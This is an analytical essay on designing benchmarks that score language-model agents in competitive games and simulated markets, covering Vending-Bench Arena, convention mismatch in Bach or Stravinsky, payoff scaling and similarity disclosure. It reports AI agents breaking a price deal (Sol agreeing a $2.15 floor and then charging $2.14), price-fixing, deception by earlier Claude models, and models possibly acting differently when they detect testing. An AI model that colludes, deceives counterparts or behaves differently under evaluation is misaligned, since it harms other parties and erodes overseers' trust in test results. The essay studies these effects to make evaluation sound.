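Researchers can change a language model's objective in the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests three prompts on models that write programs to play repeated games, where opponents can read the programs. All three prompts tell the model to maximise its own final score. One adds that it should cooperate when possible, and another suggests misleading the opponent. This tests different ways of pursuing points, but not the effect of asking a model to finish ahead.

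Willis and colleagues' request for aggressive strategies doesn't test that either, because it specifies a style of play, not a different goal. They noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. That could be a sign of caring about rank, but it is also a simple way to detect exploitation, since a player who has fallen well behind has been cooperating while the other defected.

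A useful experiment would have models play the same game twice, once when told to maximise their points and once when told to finish ahead of their opponent. The game would include a move that takes 1 point from the player and 10 from the opponent. A model playing only to maximise its points should never use this move, but a model playing to finish ahead usually should. If a model used it under both instructions, the organiser would know that telling it to maximise points was not enough to make it do so.

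### Competing in a shared market

Vending-Bench, a 2026 business simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, is closer to how people might use such agents. A language model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the main score in the single-player version is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

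TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished an Arena round in July 2026 with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5 had led the single-player version with an average of $11,182. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's Arena result, apparently by mistake. The change of leader suggests that doing well among rivals takes different skills from doing well alone, though a $400 gap in one round could be luck.

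Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol treated the other models. The models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A model that cared only about its own money might make the same price cut as Sol, even though the cut looks like an attempt to beat the other models. If three machines charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents for every customer in the market. If one machine drops its price by a cent and gets all the customers, it earns 64 cents for each. Sol's price cut is therefore equivalent to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't show that Sol wanted to lower its rivals' balances to improve its rank.

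### Agents that learn incompatible conventions

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, but when a game has several, two agents can each learn to cooperate and still fail to cooperate when they play each other. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, demonstrates this with a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, one gets 4 points and the other gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

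Stastny and colleagues tested agents trained with LOLA, a learning method in which each agent takes into account how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns. Pairs that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 points a round. When the pairs came from different training runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much in total. Each agent had learned a workable arrangement, but agents from different runs had often learned different ones.

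The other experiment used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, which punishes defections. Some agents learned to maximise the players' combined points, which means choosing Bach. Others learned to avoid unequal results, which means choosing Stravinsky. The results for agents from separate training runs were:

| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both maximise the total** | 3.87 | 0.97 |
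| **Both avoid inequality** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **One of each** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the mixed pairs, each agent's idea of cooperation looks like defection to the other.

This is a problem for both common scoring rules. If every agent plays both positions equally often, a total-maximiser averages 2.42 points with its own kind, an inequality-avoider averages 2 with its own kind, and mixed pairs draw 0–0. Total-maximisers therefore rank first on points if they make up more than about 45% of the opponents, and inequality-avoiders rank first if total-maximisers make up less than that. The ranking would mostly reflect which convention was more common. Win rates would be even less informative, because every agent would have a win rate of about one half. Mixed pairs draw, two inequality-avoiders draw 2–2, and two total-maximisers each win in one position and lose in the other.

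Self-play scores would not show the problem at all, which is a good reason to include cross-play between separately trained agents. Stastny and colleagues also suggest letting agents announce, before the game begins, which arrangements they would accept. But an agent that insists on its favourite arrangement can exploit one that will accept either.

### Payoff size and wording

Multiplying every payoff by ten has no effect on a strategy like TFT, which doesn't use the payoffs, but it can change how a language model plays. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs at the normal scale, a tenth of it and ten times it. GPT-4o became more selfish when the payoffs were small, Mistral Large did the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

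These results come from older models and are hard to interpret. The article describes the numbers as payoffs in one place and as penalties in another, and only penalties fit the option it calls cooperation. The article suggests that Claude may have misread the smallest values in Vietnamese and tried to increase its penalties. Several models also behaved differently in the English and Vietnamese versions.

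An organiser who wants to combine several games should rescale the scores after the matches rather than change the numbers in the prompt, since changing the prompt might also change how the models play. Running a few matches with the prompt's numbers at different scales would show whether a ranking depends on their size.

### Similarity and self-matches

Language models may also behave differently if they know they are playing a copy. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were, on a scale from 0% to 100%, to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

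Six of the models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They switched completely to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

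The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them were still trying to maximise their own points. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2 × the similarity score and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. This reasoning is controversial, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause a separate player to do so.

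The result of a self-match can therefore depend on what the organiser tells the models. Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro would earn about 1 point each if they knew nothing about each other, and 2 each if told that they were 100% similar. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini would earn 1 each in both cases. An organiser could move DeepSeek up the ranking by including self-matches and revealing who is playing, but the increase would not reflect better cooperation with strangers.

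Some models also responded to meaningless similarity scores. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that a score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it, but Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. In a benchmark, a casual remark that two agents are alike could therefore inflate the cooperation rate. The safest approach is to give every pair the same information about each other, or to run self-matches both with and without disclosure and report the results separately.

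### New versions of a model

A hand-written strategy from 1980 still plays as it did then, barring bugs, but a language model's successor may play quite differently from its predecessor. For example, in Kundu and colleagues' one-shot game, GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection, while GPT-5.4 mini always defected.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price-fixing, but less than earlier Claude models, and showed none of the deceptive behaviour Andon Labs had seen in them. Opus 4.8 also performed worse on the benchmark. Its lower final balance makes it look like a weaker model, but the difference may partly come from its refusal to earn money by deceiving others. Comparing versions fairly requires running both against the same partners with the same prompts, and reporting how they earned their money as well as how much.

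### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

There are serious objections to judging deployed agents by any of these experiments. The games are much simpler than real negotiations or markets, and the prisoner's dilemma appears in language models' training text. When Willis and colleagues disguised the game as a diplomatic or business problem, the models still seemed to recognise it and applied standard game theory. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If a model cooperates only because it failed to detect a chance to gain by defecting, a more capable version may stop cooperating.

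Small changes in wording can matter too, as the meaningless similarity scores show. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing for this. Its case study keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and changes how the prompt presents the model's persona, the rules and the record of earlier moves, with 30 runs for each version. The model plays against four simple strategies, including TFT and AllD, in one set of runs and against an identically configured model in another. A benchmark organiser could vary the prompts in the same way and check whether the ranking stays the same.

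The objection is strongest against claims that a particular model is cooperative. More realistic games help, but they make it harder to tell whether a low score reflects unwillingness to cooperate or a lack of skill. Scores in the Concordia Contest also varied widely, even among its held-out scenarios. One alternative is to test narrower properties, such as whether an agent retaliates, keeps promises or accepts a loss to harm a rival, each in many different settings. Researchers can then use full simulations to check whether those properties predict what happens when the agents interact.

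The objection is much weaker against conclusions about the scoring rules. A win rate would treat two equally rich companies the same as two equally bankrupt ones, no matter who is playing. A small game is enough to reveal flaws like this, and making the game more realistic doesn't remove them.
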